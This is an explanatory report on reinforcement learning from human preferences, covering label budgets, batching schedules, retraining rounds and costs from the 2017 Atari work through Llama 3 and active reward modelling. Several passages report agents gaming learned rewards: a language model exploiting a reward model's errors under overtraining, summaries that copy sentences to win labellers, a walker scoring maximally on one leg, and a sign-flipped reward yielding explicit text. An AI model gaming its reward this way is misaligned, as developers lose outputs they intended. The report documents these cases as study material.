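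Their procedure was more clearly divided into rounds than the one from 2017. In each round, the agent trained for 100,000 steps with a fixed reward model, and the reward model then learned from any new labels. There were 500 rounds, and neither network was restarted between them. A program supplied labels after every round, but people supplied them only about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. A full run with human labels had about 42 labelling sessions over roughly 250 hours. The sessions averaged 150 labels, which took 12 minutes at the researchers' rate of 750 labels an hour.

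Human labels gave clearly worse results than computed ones on three of the nine games in this study. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to labelling errors and to people's attempts to reward promising behaviour that earned no points. The longer gaps between labelling sessions may also have contributed, since the experiment changed both the labeller and the frequency of labels.

### Random queries as a rival

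In another 2017 test, Christiano and colleagues replaced the selection rule with random pairs. They concluded that their rule was a crude approximation and that it impaired performance on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues later dropped the rule because it did no better than random pairs and the ensemble slowed down the reward model's updates.

The rule measures only how much the models disagree about a pair. A strange clip that the agent will never produce again can cause a lot of disagreement, but labelling it would do little to improve the agent's later behaviour. Christiano and colleagues note that the system would ideally select queries by how much the answer is expected to improve the agent, but they left this to future work.

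The choice between clips and single frames made a larger difference. In a test with computed labels on the robot tasks, agents did much worse when the comparisons covered single frames. Christiano and colleagues say that matching the clip results with single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips were more helpful per label but less helpful per frame. People needed some time just to understand a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length beyond which answering time grew in proportion to clip length.

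### $25 of computation and $36 of labour

In the longer version of their study, Christiano and colleagues compare the costs of computation and labelling for an Atari run. A virtual machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80, a GPU of that period, cost about $700 a month, so a day of training cost about $25. Five thousand labels took about five hours, which came to $36 at the US minimum wage. They infer that further savings on labels already bring "diminishing returns", because computation costs about as much as non-expert labelling. The version in the conference proceedings omits the comparison and the inference.

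The inference holds at those prices. The two costs came to $61, so even free labels would have cut the total by only 59%. A label cost 0.7 cents, and one complete training run cost as much as about 3,500 labels. A method that halved the number of labels would have saved $18, less than the price of one more run.

It doesn't hold at most of the label prices given earlier. The table changes only the price of a label, leaving the 5,000 labels and the $25 run the same.

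| Price of a label | Cost of 5,000 labels | Saved by halving the labels | Training runs that the saving would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 cents (short clips, 2017) | $36 | $18 | 0.7 |
| 1 cent (AI labels) | $50 | $25 | 1 |
| $1.30 (ordinary human labels on text) | $6,500 | $3,250 | 130 |
| $86 (expert labels) | $430,000 | $215,000 | 8,600 |

The 2017 conclusion therefore depends on people being able to judge the tasks in four seconds. Newer hardware wouldn't change this much, since a day on one H100 at $3 an hour costs $72 and the run would probably finish sooner. Language models need a separate calculation because their training also costs far more.

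The estimate also leaves out some costs. It covers one successful run, not the failed attempts and repeats that research requires, and it includes labellers' pay only for the time they spend answering. Contractors signed up for time slots and were told that the server would occasionally run out of clips, in which case they should wait a minute. Longer training further increases computation's share of the cost. If the 250-hour runs of 2018 had used a machine at the same monthly price, each would have cost about $243 in computation, compared with $66 for nine hours of labelling at the minimum wage.

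### Rescoring old experience

Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning algorithms that learn only from the agent's latest behaviour and then discard it. This suits a changing reward because no old scores remain in use, but the agent has to produce a great deal of new behaviour. Off-policy methods store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from each step many times, so the stored scores become out of date when the reward model changes.

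Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, solved this by rescoring the whole buffer after every update of the reward model. A stored step contains the situation, the action, the score and the next situation. The agent learns from it by moving its estimate of the action's value towards

score + 0.99 × value of the next situation

An old step can be reused once its score is replaced, because only the score came from the reward model. What the robot did and what happened next do not depend on people's preferences. If an early reward model gave 0.5 to each step in which a robot lay still, and later labels reduced this to 0.1, the agent would keep learning from the 0.5 unless the old steps were rescored.

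Rescoring passes each stored step through a small reward model once and needs no new simulation, but the total computation grows with the number of labelling sessions. With ten sessions spread over 200,000 steps, PEBBLE rescores about one million steps in total. With 1,400 sessions of one label each, it would rescore about 140 million.

Ibarz and colleagues had already avoided this problem in 2018. Their reward model computed scores each time the agent drew a batch of old steps to learn from, so the buffer didn't store any. The amount of scoring then depends on how much the agent trains, not on how often labels arrive, so updating the reward model after every label would add no rescoring work.

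PEBBLE's other main addition improves the first queries. An untrained agent moves randomly, which is hard to judge, so PEBBLE first trains it for 10,000 steps without labels, rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar situations. The reward for a situation is the logarithm of its distance from its k-th nearest neighbour among those already visited. If k is 1 and the agent has been at positions 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line, position 1 earns log 1 = 0 and position 10 earns log 8 = 2.08. As a result, the first clips that people see show a wider range of behaviour.

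### PEBBLE's labels and results

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with computed labels on three simulated walking and running tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and six simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. With 1,400 labels on the walking and running tasks, PEBBLE did as well as the same off-policy algorithm trained on the true reward. A version of the 2017 method that used PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm, did worse than PPO trained on the true reward, even with as many as 2,100 labels.

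On Quadruped, a four-legged walking task, the researchers separated the effects of the two additions. Rescoring improved the results significantly, and the unlabelled exploration improved them further. The exploration also helped the PPO version on two of the three tasks, so its benefit doesn't depend on stored experience.

PEBBLE taught the one-legged robot a backflip from 50 human labels, compared with the 900 used in 2017. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers in both studies supplied the labels themselves, judged the results by watching them, and never ran the two methods side by side with the same labeller. PEBBLE also used 200 human labels to teach a two-legged robot to walk on both legs, after an agent trained on the standard reward formula had earned the maximum score by walking on one.

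PEBBLE collects labels in sessions, and the agent trains between them without restarting. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses PEBBLE with other label budgets. The last column of the table shows each budget divided by the number of labels per session.

| Tasks | Total labels | Labels per session | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE: Walker, Cheetah | 400, 700 or 1,400 | 40, 70 or 140 | 10 |
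| PEBBLE: Quadruped | 400, 700 or 1,400 | 20, 35 or 70 | 20 |
| PEBBLE: four Meta-World tasks | 2,500 to 10,000 | 64 | 39 to 156 |
| PEBBLE: Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 25,000 or 50,000 | 128 | 195 or 391 |
| B-Pref: Walker, Quadruped | 500, 1,000 or 2,000 | 50, 100 or 200 | 10 |
| B-Pref: Button Press, Sweep Into | 10,000 or 20,000 | 50 or 100 | 200 |

The larger budgets use either larger batches or more sessions. No two of these settings have the same number of labels but different numbers of sessions, so the results can't show how much an extra session helps.

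The robot-arm label budgets would also be demanding for real people. At four seconds each, 50,000 labels would take a person 56 hours, split into 391 sessions of about eight and a half minutes. The simulated teacher answers immediately.

### What B-Pref found about budgets

The benchmark's simulated teachers imitate human weaknesses. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one chooses at random with probabilities set by the Bradley–Terry formula, one gives more weight to the end of a clip, one skips pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour, and one declares a tie when two clips are nearly equal. Wrong answers often led to much worse agents. On Quadruped, agents did better when the teacher could skip queries or declare ties than when it always picked a winner, so a smaller number of clear answers can be more useful than a larger number of forced choices.

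Lee and colleagues also tested how to spread the labels over training. They compared sessions of equal size with two other schedules that used the same total number of labels. One started with sessions twice as large and then reduced them, as in 2017. The other started with sessions half the size and then increased them, as batched bandit algorithms do. Neither schedule gave a big gain in most tasks. These results give little support to Biyik and colleagues' suggestion to start with small batches, although that suggestion came from work on robots that involved learning only a few weights and did not train an agent.

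The choice of queries mattered more on difficult tasks. On Quadruped, labelling pairs with uncertain predictions produced better agents than labelling random pairs. Choosing clips for variety alone did no better than random choice and took longer. In the earlier PEBBLE experiments, uncertain pairs had the same advantage on Quadruped but none on Walker and Cheetah. These results fit the mixed record of the 2017 rule. A developer can't assume that using more computation to choose queries will reduce the number of labels needed.

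### The same tasks in 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods keep PEBBLE's alternation of labelling sessions and continued training. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) collects 50 labels per session, over 10 sessions for Walker and 20 for Quadruped. It adds the learned reward to one that developers already have, such as a reward derived from 50 demonstrations. The label count doesn't include the human work of providing those demonstrations. *SENIOR* (2025) adds new rules for choosing queries and for exploration, and tests them on six Meta-World tasks and a physical robot. It describes the perfectly consistent simulated teacher as setting an upper limit on performance.

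*PB²* (2025) uses a population of agents to explore different possible preferences, and allows only four to 20 labels in its simple navigation tasks. Training several agents to save a few labels makes sense when labels are expensive, but at the 2017 price, 20 labels cost 14 cents.

Other researchers use offline preference learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and people label pairs from that collection. *PAWS* (2026) compares budgets of 50 and 500 labels, and *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 100 or 200 labels with one expert demonstration. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes a fixed budget of 2,000 pairs as standard. Some of the offline methods it compares choose their queries actively, so they can refit the reward model between queries without running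 the agent in the simulator.

These small budgets are consistent with the failure of early labels in 2017, because a recorded collection can already contain skilled behaviour that an untrained Atari agent can't show. The label budget also excludes the computation and human effort that produced the recordings. Some benchmarks are also poor tests of the labels. *Search-Based Credit Assignment* avoids D4RL, a popular collection of recordings, because earlier research found that agents can score highly on it even with incorrect rewards. *PAWS* uses D4RL for four of its 14 tasks.

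Few of these studies use real people as labellers. For *OPRIDE* (2026), 15 people with gaming experience compared recorded play from five Atari games, and its method did better than the others tested. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaces the human labeller on Meta-World with a model that interprets images, and measures labelling effort by the number of calls to that model. An ordinary comparison takes one call and one that starts with a written analysis takes two, so the extra call is wasted if the analysis doesn't make the answers more accurate.

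## Language models retrained in stages: from GPT-2 to weekly batches

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method used for Atari games to a language model. They collected labels throughout a single training run because they expected this to be crucial, but by the end of the project they recommended collecting them in large batches instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta later trained language models in rounds, using such batches.

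The agent was a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two style tasks, it continued passages from books in a happy or vividly descriptive style. In two others, it summarised Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers from Scale AI picked the best of four outputs.

### A timetable for 60,000 labels

During a run, the agent wrote two million texts, and PPO adjusted it to raise their scores. Each text counts as one episode. Before episode n, the researchers required

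l(n) = l(0) + (L − l(0)) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

labels, where l(0) is the number at the start of training and L is the total. The largest summarisation runs had 60,000 labels. Suppose one of them started with 3,000.

| Episodes completed | Labels required |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 500,000 | 27,938 |
| 1,000,000 | 45,750 |
| 1,500,000 | 56,438 |
| 2,000,000 | 60,000 |

As on Atari, labelling is fastest at the start. Three quarters of the other 57,000 labels arrive in the first half of the run.

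Training paused if labels ran late. The system sent out more queries whenever the number sent so far fell below l(n) + 1,000, so the labellers always had about 1,000 queries waiting, but their answers were about a slightly older version of the agent. In this example, the agent completes about 18,000 episodes over the first 1,000 queries in the schedule, and about 36,000 over 1,000 queries halfway through.

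The researchers trained the reward model 20 times, once before the first episode and 19 times during the run, at equal steps in the number of labels. Each time they went back to the original GPT-2 with a new, random final layer and made one pass through all the labels so far. With steps of 3,000, the 20 trainings process

3,000 + 6,000 + … + 60,000 = 630,000 labels,

which is 10.5 times as many as a single training on all 60,000. If the run started with 15,000 labels, the total would be about 750,000.

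Each label covers four summaries, so refitting the reward model from scratch meant processing about 2.5 million summaries instead of 240,000. The agent is a network of the same size, and PPO made four training passes over each of its two million texts, or eight million in all, not counting the computation needed to generate them. Refitting the reward model therefore added less than a third to the training computation. Restarting the agent 20 times would have added far more, and the researchers didn't do that.

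### Summaries needed fresh labels and happy sentences didn't

For comparison, the researchers also trained agents using only labels collected beforehand on the starting model's outputs. Labellers then compared the two kinds of agent on 1,024 texts per task, with three people voting on each.

| Task | Labels | Preferred the agent with continuing labels | Preferred the agent with all labels first |
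|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |
| Happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |

The study's introduction puts the figure for Reddit summaries at 71%, but its table of results has 64%.

The advantage on summaries is less certain than a sample of 1,024 texts might suggest, because two training runs with identical settings can produce different results. On the Reddit posts, an agent trained with 60,000 continuing labels won only 40% of comparisons against one trained with 30,000. If chance can make twice as many labels look worse by that margin, it could also account for much of a 64% win rate. Continuing labels also raised the summaries' average word overlap with human-written ones from 25.6 to 28.7 on news articles, a gain the researchers admit may be largely noise, but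 only from 11.1 to 11.2 on Reddit posts. The best evidence for a real effect is that labellers preferred the summaries produced with continuing labels by about the same margin on both datasets.

Distribution shift can explain the difference between the tasks, but the agent's behaviour shifted in the style tasks too. The researchers set the penalty on the happy continuations so that log(π/ρ) averaged about 10. This made each of a continuation's 24 tokens (words or parts of words) about 1.5 times as likely, on average, as under the starting model, a GPT-2 that the researchers had first fine-tuned on books. The early labels probably remained useful because a happy sentence is easy to recognise, whoever wrote it. Ziegler and colleagues note that pretrained language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few examples.

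A reward model for summaries must detect whether a statement agrees with the article. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from the original GPT-2 and found six accurate. The agent trained on 60,000 labels collected throughout training produced 26 accurate summaries, mainly by copying whole sentences. Labels on the original model's outputs would have included few accurate summaries to learn from, and the agent trained on those labels alone often made false statements.

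The researchers hadn't wanted this agent to copy so much, but labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, perhaps because they could check accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences. Fresh labels had kept the reward model matched to the labellers' habits, which differed from what the researchers meant by a good summary.

### Why Ziegler and colleagues recommended batches

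The researchers blamed continuous labelling for making poor labels harder to detect. Scale AI had to check its workers' quality while returning answers quickly. By the time it identified a careless worker, some of that person's labels might already have reached the reward model. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had ended. On Reddit summaries, they agreed with each other about 61% of the time but with the labellers only 38% or 46% of the time (the study gives both figures). Choosing at random among the four options would give 25% agreement.

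Continuous labelling also complicated the software. Labelling, reward-model training and agent training ran as one connected system, so a bug in any part could break the whole run. To find a fault in the learning itself, the researchers often had to switch back to a fixed set of labels, study one part alone, and reconnect everything.

One bug reversed the sign of the reward. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the agent learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggest letting any labeller stop a run, as workers can stop Toyota's assembly lines.

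The researchers planned to use batches in future, keeping the reward model fixed while the agent trained and then collecting labels on the new agent's outputs. This would let labellers take much longer over each batch and let a team repeat any one step without running the others. They still favoured refitting the reward model from scratch on all labels, because human labels are expensive and there would never be very many.

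Their comparison doesn't measure how much better labels from slower batches might be, because even the agents that had all their labels at the start learned from labels that Scale AI collected under the same time pressure.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives some idea of what careful labelling can add by comparing three ways of collecting human labels for a reward model. When people read only the conversation and two responses, the reward model's benchmark score rose by 0.4 points. Adding notes on the task and guidelines raised the gain to 1.1 points, and access to search engines and other language models raised it to 3.2. Each method used a different subset of the data, and results could differ by up to 0.6 points between subsets, so only the last result stands out clearly. Looking things up takes time, which a team can allow more easily if no agent is waiting for the label.

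### OpenAI's switch to large batches

Several members of the same team followed this advice a year later. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) sent labellers large batches of summary pairs and retrained their models on all the labels collected so far. They call this "offline", although it involved several rounds. They changed their methods during the project, so the rounds weren't exact repeats.

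The researchers gave labellers detailed training and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. On a sample of the comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures are for choices between two summaries, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2019 figures, which are for choices among four options.

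The final set had 64,832 comparisons. After adjusting for length, people preferred summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter agent to human-written ones about 65% of the time. This agent was nearly nine times the size of the GPT-2 model from 2019, and the study had no comparison group with continuously collected labels, so the improvement can't be credited to batches alone.

Labelling took thousands of hours. Even at 2,000 hours, each comparison would have taken nearly two minutes, compared with four seconds for an Atari clip. Reinforcement learning for the largest agent took about 320 GPU-days. At the $1.20 an hour used earlier for an A100, that would cost $9,200, about the same as 7,100 labels at $1.30 each. The same run should take fewer hours on an A100, which is probably faster than the GPUs used in 2020. Still, training that agent 20 times would have taken 6,400 GPU-days.

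Stiennon and colleagues also found that, between 8,000 and 64,000 labels of the same kind, each doubling raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. On this trend, the gain from 8,000 more labels falls from 1.1 points when starting at 8,000 to 0.2 when starting at 56,000. Retraining after every 8,000 labels therefore becomes less worthwhile as the total grows, unless the new labels cover outputs that the earlier ones missed.

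Their test of overtraining shows why such outputs matter. They trained agents increasingly strongly against one early reward model and asked people to judge the summaries. People's ratings rose at first and then fell. With enough training, the summaries the reward model scored highest tended to be the ones people liked least.

### Anthropic's weekly models

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes more regular retraining at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, mostly one with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. For the harmlessness labels, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response.

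| Source of the responses | Helpfulness labels | Harmlessness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several samples, usually 16, according to a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF and updated about once a week | 22,000 | none |

The weekly updates continued for about five weeks, so the researchers collected roughly 4,400 labels a week. People answered more queries than the table shows because, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, the researchers left out every comparison in which the worker reported only the weakest preference.

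In each update, the researchers mixed the new labels with all the old ones, then trained new reward models and new language models in turn, rather than continuing to train the previous week's model. They often had several versions answering crowdworkers at the same time, partly because reinforcement learning narrows the range of responses a single model gives.

They retrained because their reward models were least reliable on the best responses, where they had few labels. To test this, they split the labels collected before the weekly updates in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained a language model to score well on the first reward model and used the second as a check. The two reward models gave similar scores until the language model had trained on about 150,000 responses. After that, the first gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the language model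 was exploiting the first model's errors.

This suggests measuring the interval between updates by how much the agent has trained. Ziegler and colleagues refitted their reward model every 100,000 episodes on average. That is close to this figure, but their model was so much smaller that the similarity may be a coincidence.

To test whether newer labels help, Bai and colleagues trained two models with the same settings and the same total number of labels. One used 44,000 labels from the first row of the table, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. The researchers show the ratings in a graph but don't give a single number for the advantage.

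The test is good evidence that a mixture with newer labels beats the same number of old ones, but weaker evidence about the weekly schedule. A third of the mixture came from choosing the best of several samples, which requires a reward model but no weekly agent. The researchers also think the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which may have made the later labels better too. The test included no other interval, such as a day or a month. Asghari and colleagues later compared one-off, periodic and continuous updates directly.

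Their reasons for updating would apply to any interval. The weekly data may also have been harder to learn from. The final reward model predicted 74% of held-out labels on the initial model's responses but 67% on the weekly models' responses, because two good responses are harder to tell apart than two poor ones.

### Llama 2: 14 batches and five versions

Meta collected far more labels for its chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) lists 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew by an average of 34% a week, from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. The first seven together contained a fifth of the labels.

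The developers trained five successive versions of the chat model on these labels, so it changed less often than new labels arrived. If the 14 batches of labels took 14 weeks, each version lasted nearly three weeks on average. The developers also used about 1.5 million public comparisons to get the reward models started, and kept them in the training mixture because they did no apparent harm.

To limit distribution shift, they collected labels on the latest models before training each new version. They also showed labellers responses from both the new version and the previous one, which let them check whether the model had got worse without running a separate evaluation.

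Up to the fourth version, the developers trained only by rejection sampling. The model generated several responses to each prompt, and they fine-tuned it on the one the reward model scored highest. They added PPO after that. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one PPO iteration took about 330 seconds. A run of 200 to 400 iterations therefore took 18 to 37 hours, short enough to fit into any week.

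The price of computation probably didn't prevent more versions either. At $1.30 each, the labels would cost $1.8 million. Five agent runs, at the $9,600 each estimated earlier for a model of this size, would cost $48,000, and 14 would cost $134,400. An extra version would need to save about 7,400 labels to pay for itself, or 3% of the last weekly batch. These estimates leave out rejection sampling, human evaluation, and the trial models that the developers compared before choosing each version. Those steps may have limited the pace more than the final run did.

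Updating also made the model worse at some things, including rhyming poems, when the developers trained the third version only on responses sampled from the second. From then on they added the best responses from all earlier versions, which they say solved the problem, though they give no figures. Training on only the newest outputs can make a model lose abilities that the new labels don't cover.

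By the third version, the model's responses scored higher than ChatGPT's more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety, according to Meta's own reward models. With GPT-4 as the judge, the last version won more than 60% of comparisons. Human evaluators found the two about equal, with the 70-billion-parameter model winning 36% of comparisons, tying 31.5% and losing 32.5%. Each version combined new labels with new prompts and sometimes a new training method, so the improvement between versions doesn't measure the gain from updating alone.

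Later labels were also less informative, because as the model improved, more of the pairs were nearly equal in quality. The helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of labels on pairs where people called one response significantly better, but only 54.7% where the difference was negligible or unclear. Meta's batches grew because the company was hiring more labellers and they were getting faster. The smaller gaps in quality would also have been a good reason to enlarge the later batches, since small gaps need many comparisons, as in the dueling bandits.

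### Llama 3: old labels for one model, new labels for the other

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds for Meta's next generation of models, the largest of which had 405 billion parameters. In each round, people compared responses from several of the latest models, and the developers used harder prompts as the models improved.

The developers trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far. They used it to select the best of 10 to 30 sampled responses to each prompt, then trained the language model to imitate the selected responses. The final step was direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model on labelled pairs without a reward model. Here they used mainly the latest labels, because those pairs came from models similar to the one being trained.

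DPO also reduces the computation needed for each round, because it trains on existing pairs of responses, while PPO has to generate new responses throughout training. The developers found that DPO needed less computation than PPO on their large models and gave better results, especially in following instructions.

They discarded every comparison in which people found the chosen response only slightly or marginally better. If nearly equal pairs became more common from round to round, as they had in the previous generation, each later round would have needed more comparisons to produce the same number of usable labels. The published statistics give the percentage of comparisons in each category (82% are general English) but not the total, so readers can't calculate the number of labels per round.

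### Rounds and costs in 2025 and 2026

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says retraining in rounds has become routine. It describes preference data and reward models in production systems as continually updated, but names no developer and gives no numbers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, calls repeated rounds effective but "expensive and time-consuming" and gives no cost figures. Such details are hard to find partly because, according to *RLHF Workflow* (2024), outside researchers can't fully obtain the data, models and training details behind the results for Claude and Llama 2.

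*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), from Meta, describes 15 generations of a social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, starting from Llama 3.1. If the generations were spread evenly over the deployment period, July 2024 to April 2025, a new one appeared about every three weeks.

The developers tested new models on users for seven days against a baseline. Seven of the eight models they deployed increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure, though engagement can rise without the answers getting better. Instruction following rose from 59.2% to 84.8% over the project. A seven-day test sets a practical lower limit on the time between deployed models, however fast the training is. The summary of results doesn't include the number of human or AI labels or the cost of a generation.

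Training rounds can also differ in kind. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a study of training in several languages, describes at least three rounds. In the second, a language model acting as a judge scored the responses. The researchers had trained the judge on 262,834 examples, which included every pair in both orders and so contained about 131,000 distinct pairs. They kept it fixed for the whole round. The third round used distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, with no reward model in the objective. Three such rounds don't imply three batches of fresh labels, so readers can infer little about labelling from a developer's number of rounds unless the report also describes what happened in each.

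Most of the PPO runs in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) took about 48 hours each on 32 H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At $3 per GPU-hour, a run would cost $4,608, as much as 3,500 ordinary human labels or 54 expert labels at the prices used earlier. If a weekly retraining used only 4,400 ordinary labels, as at Anthropic in 2022, the agent's run would cost almost as much as the labels.

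## Refitting only the last layer of a reward model

A training run for a large language model can cost thousands of dollars, and refitting a full-size reward model costs a few dollars each time. Developers can cut the cost of refitting to cents by keeping the large network fixed, using its internal representation of each response as a list of features, and fitting only a small model to those features. They can then use new labels to improve the choice of queries almost immediately, without retraining the agent.

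### Reading each response once

If the final layer of a reward model is linear, the score is a weighted sum of features, as in Bıyık and Sadigh's robot tasks. Here the network supplies thousands of features, so they don't have to be written by hand. Let x be the difference between two responses' representations. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, fitting the weights to labels is logistic regression on x, a simple statistical method.

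A model with 8 billion parameters typically has a representation of 4,096 numbers. Adding one label to an information matrix of that size takes 4,096², or about 17 million, multiplications, one for each pair of entries in x. Training all 8 billion parameters on 1,000 tokens of text takes about six operations per parameter per token, or roughly 5 × 10^13 in total, which is more than a million times as many. Even refitting all 4,096 weights to 10,000 labels, in ten steps of a standard fitting method, takes only about 4 × 10^12 operations.

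Refitting only the last layer saves much less computation on a response that the network hasn't processed before. Processing 1,000 tokens without training takes about 1.6 × 10^13 operations, a third as many as training on them. The large saving comes from storing each response's representation, which developers can reuse in every later round because the network is fixed. Training the whole network would change all the representations, so the network would have to process every candidate response again before the next selection.

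### Far apart in representation, close in reward

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, a study they first released as *Reviving The Classics*, choose queries by their Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the labels determine the weights. For a set of pairs it is

I = Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ

where p is the current model's prediction that the first response wins. Their selection rule looks for the batch that makes the determinant of I largest. This is D-optimal design, as in the cartpole study, with the extra factor p(1 − p).

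That factor is the variance of the answer. It is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win, 0.09 when one has a 90% chance of winning, and 0.01 when one has a 99% chance. For the same difference in representation, a label on an evenly matched pair therefore carries 2.8 times as much information as a label on a pair where one response has a 90% chance. The other factor, x xᵀ, grows with the square of the distance between the two representations.

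According to lecture slides from Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, adding a single pair multiplies the determinant of the information matrix I by 1 + p(1 − p) xᵀI⁻¹x. This invented example has two features, each with weight 1, and I starts as the identity matrix, which has a determinant of 1.

| Pair | Difference in features | Score gap | p(1 − p) | Squared distance | Determinant after adding the pair |
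|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: different styles, equally good | 2, −2 | 0 | 0.25 | 8 | **3.00** |
| 2: one clearly better | 2, 2 | 4 | 0.018 | 8 | 1.14 |
| 3: nearly identical | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.13 |

Pair 1 is far more informative than the others because its responses differ a lot and people could still choose either one. The answer to pair 2 is almost certain in advance, and the responses in pair 3 are too similar for a choice between them to reveal much about the weights.

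The rule doesn't always prefer toss-ups. Pair 1 is a toss-up because its two differences cancel out, but if responses differ in only one feature, moving them further apart also widens the score gap. With a weight of 1, the information then peaks at 0.44 at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. It is 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.28 at a gap of 4.

The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes uncertainty sampling as a common alternative. This method picks the pairs on which the reward model is least confident. It ranks pairs 1 and 3 equally because both have even odds.

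### Filling a batch

Finding the best 125 pairs among 20,000 would take far too long, so Shen and colleagues use an approximation. They start with all the candidates included, calculate how fast the determinant would fall if each pair's weight in the sum were reduced, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. By the formula for the derivative of a determinant, each pair's effect is proportional to p(1 − p) xᵀM⁻¹x, where M is the information matrix of the whole pool.

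This takes little computation, but it compares each pair with the pool and not with the other pairs in the batch, so it can select near copies, like greedy selection in the robot study. A variant called past-aware D-optimal design adds the information from earlier labels, which lowers the scores of pairs that repeat earlier questions. In the example above, a second copy of pair 1 would raise the determinant from 3 to 5, a factor of 1.67 instead of 3. The variant can account for repeats only between batches, which may be one reason smaller batches gave better results.

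### Eight rules and four batch sizes

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, using responses and representations from three language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. Besides the two versions of D-optimal design, the rules included:

- **Entropy:** choose the pairs with predictions closest to 50%.
- **Maximum difference:** choose the pairs with the largest predicted score gap.
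- **Design matrix:** maximise the determinant without the factor p(1 − p).
- **Coreset:** choose a small set of pairs that should lead to nearly the same model as the full pool.
- **BatchBALD:** choose a batch whose answers have high mutual information with the model's parameters.

The eighth was presumably random selection.

In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts with ten responses each and took 20,000 of the 22,500 possible pairs as candidates. They selected 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 of these for labelling. Other reward models labelled the selected pairs in place of people.

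The small model on top was a network with three hidden layers of 64 units. The selection rule used only the last of these layers, so its information matrix had 64 rows and columns instead of thousands. After each batch, the researchers retrained this whole small network on all the labels so far, but left the language model unchanged. The phrase "refitting only the last layer" is therefore slightly misleading here, because the last layer determines the queries but the layers just below it also learn from the answers.

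Shen and colleagues measured how well the reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was. The two D-optimal rules did best on both measures and varied less between the five repeated runs. They also improved as the batches got smaller, while the other rules showed no clear trend. The paper presents the label savings as curves and gives no overall percentage.

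In most cases, all the methods learned faster when a query could compare responses to different prompts, and the entropy rule improved most. A reward model can easily label such pairs because it scores every response. A person may find it much harder to judge whether a good recipe is better than a good apology, so this gain may not carry over to human labels.

### Rounds that cost less than one label

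Retraining the small network on 10,000 labels took "only a few minutes on a GPU server". Five minutes on one GPU at $3 an hour would cost 25 cents. If the 5,000 candidate responses averaged 1,000 tokens including the prompt, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 8 × 10^16 operations to read them. An H100 running at a plausible 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take 200 seconds, which would cost 17 cents.

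The round then costs 42 cents, not counting the computation to generate the responses. F is about 0.3 for ordinary human labels at $1.30 each and 0.005 for expert labels at $86 each. In the length example, asking one question at a time is cheapest at both values. With AI labels at one cent each, F is 42, and two rounds would be cheapest.

A batch of 125 ordinary labels costs $162.50, and the computation adds only 0.3% to that. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend small batches with frequent retraining. Their smallest batch was 125, so their experiments don't show whether ten labels at a time would be better still. Waiting for labellers could also cost more than the computation.

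### A third to two thirds fewer labels

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) uses human labels from existing datasets. Its method needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries. If random selection needed 10,000 labels in each case, the method would save $4,290 on Reddit summaries and $8,840 on news summaries at $1.30 per label.

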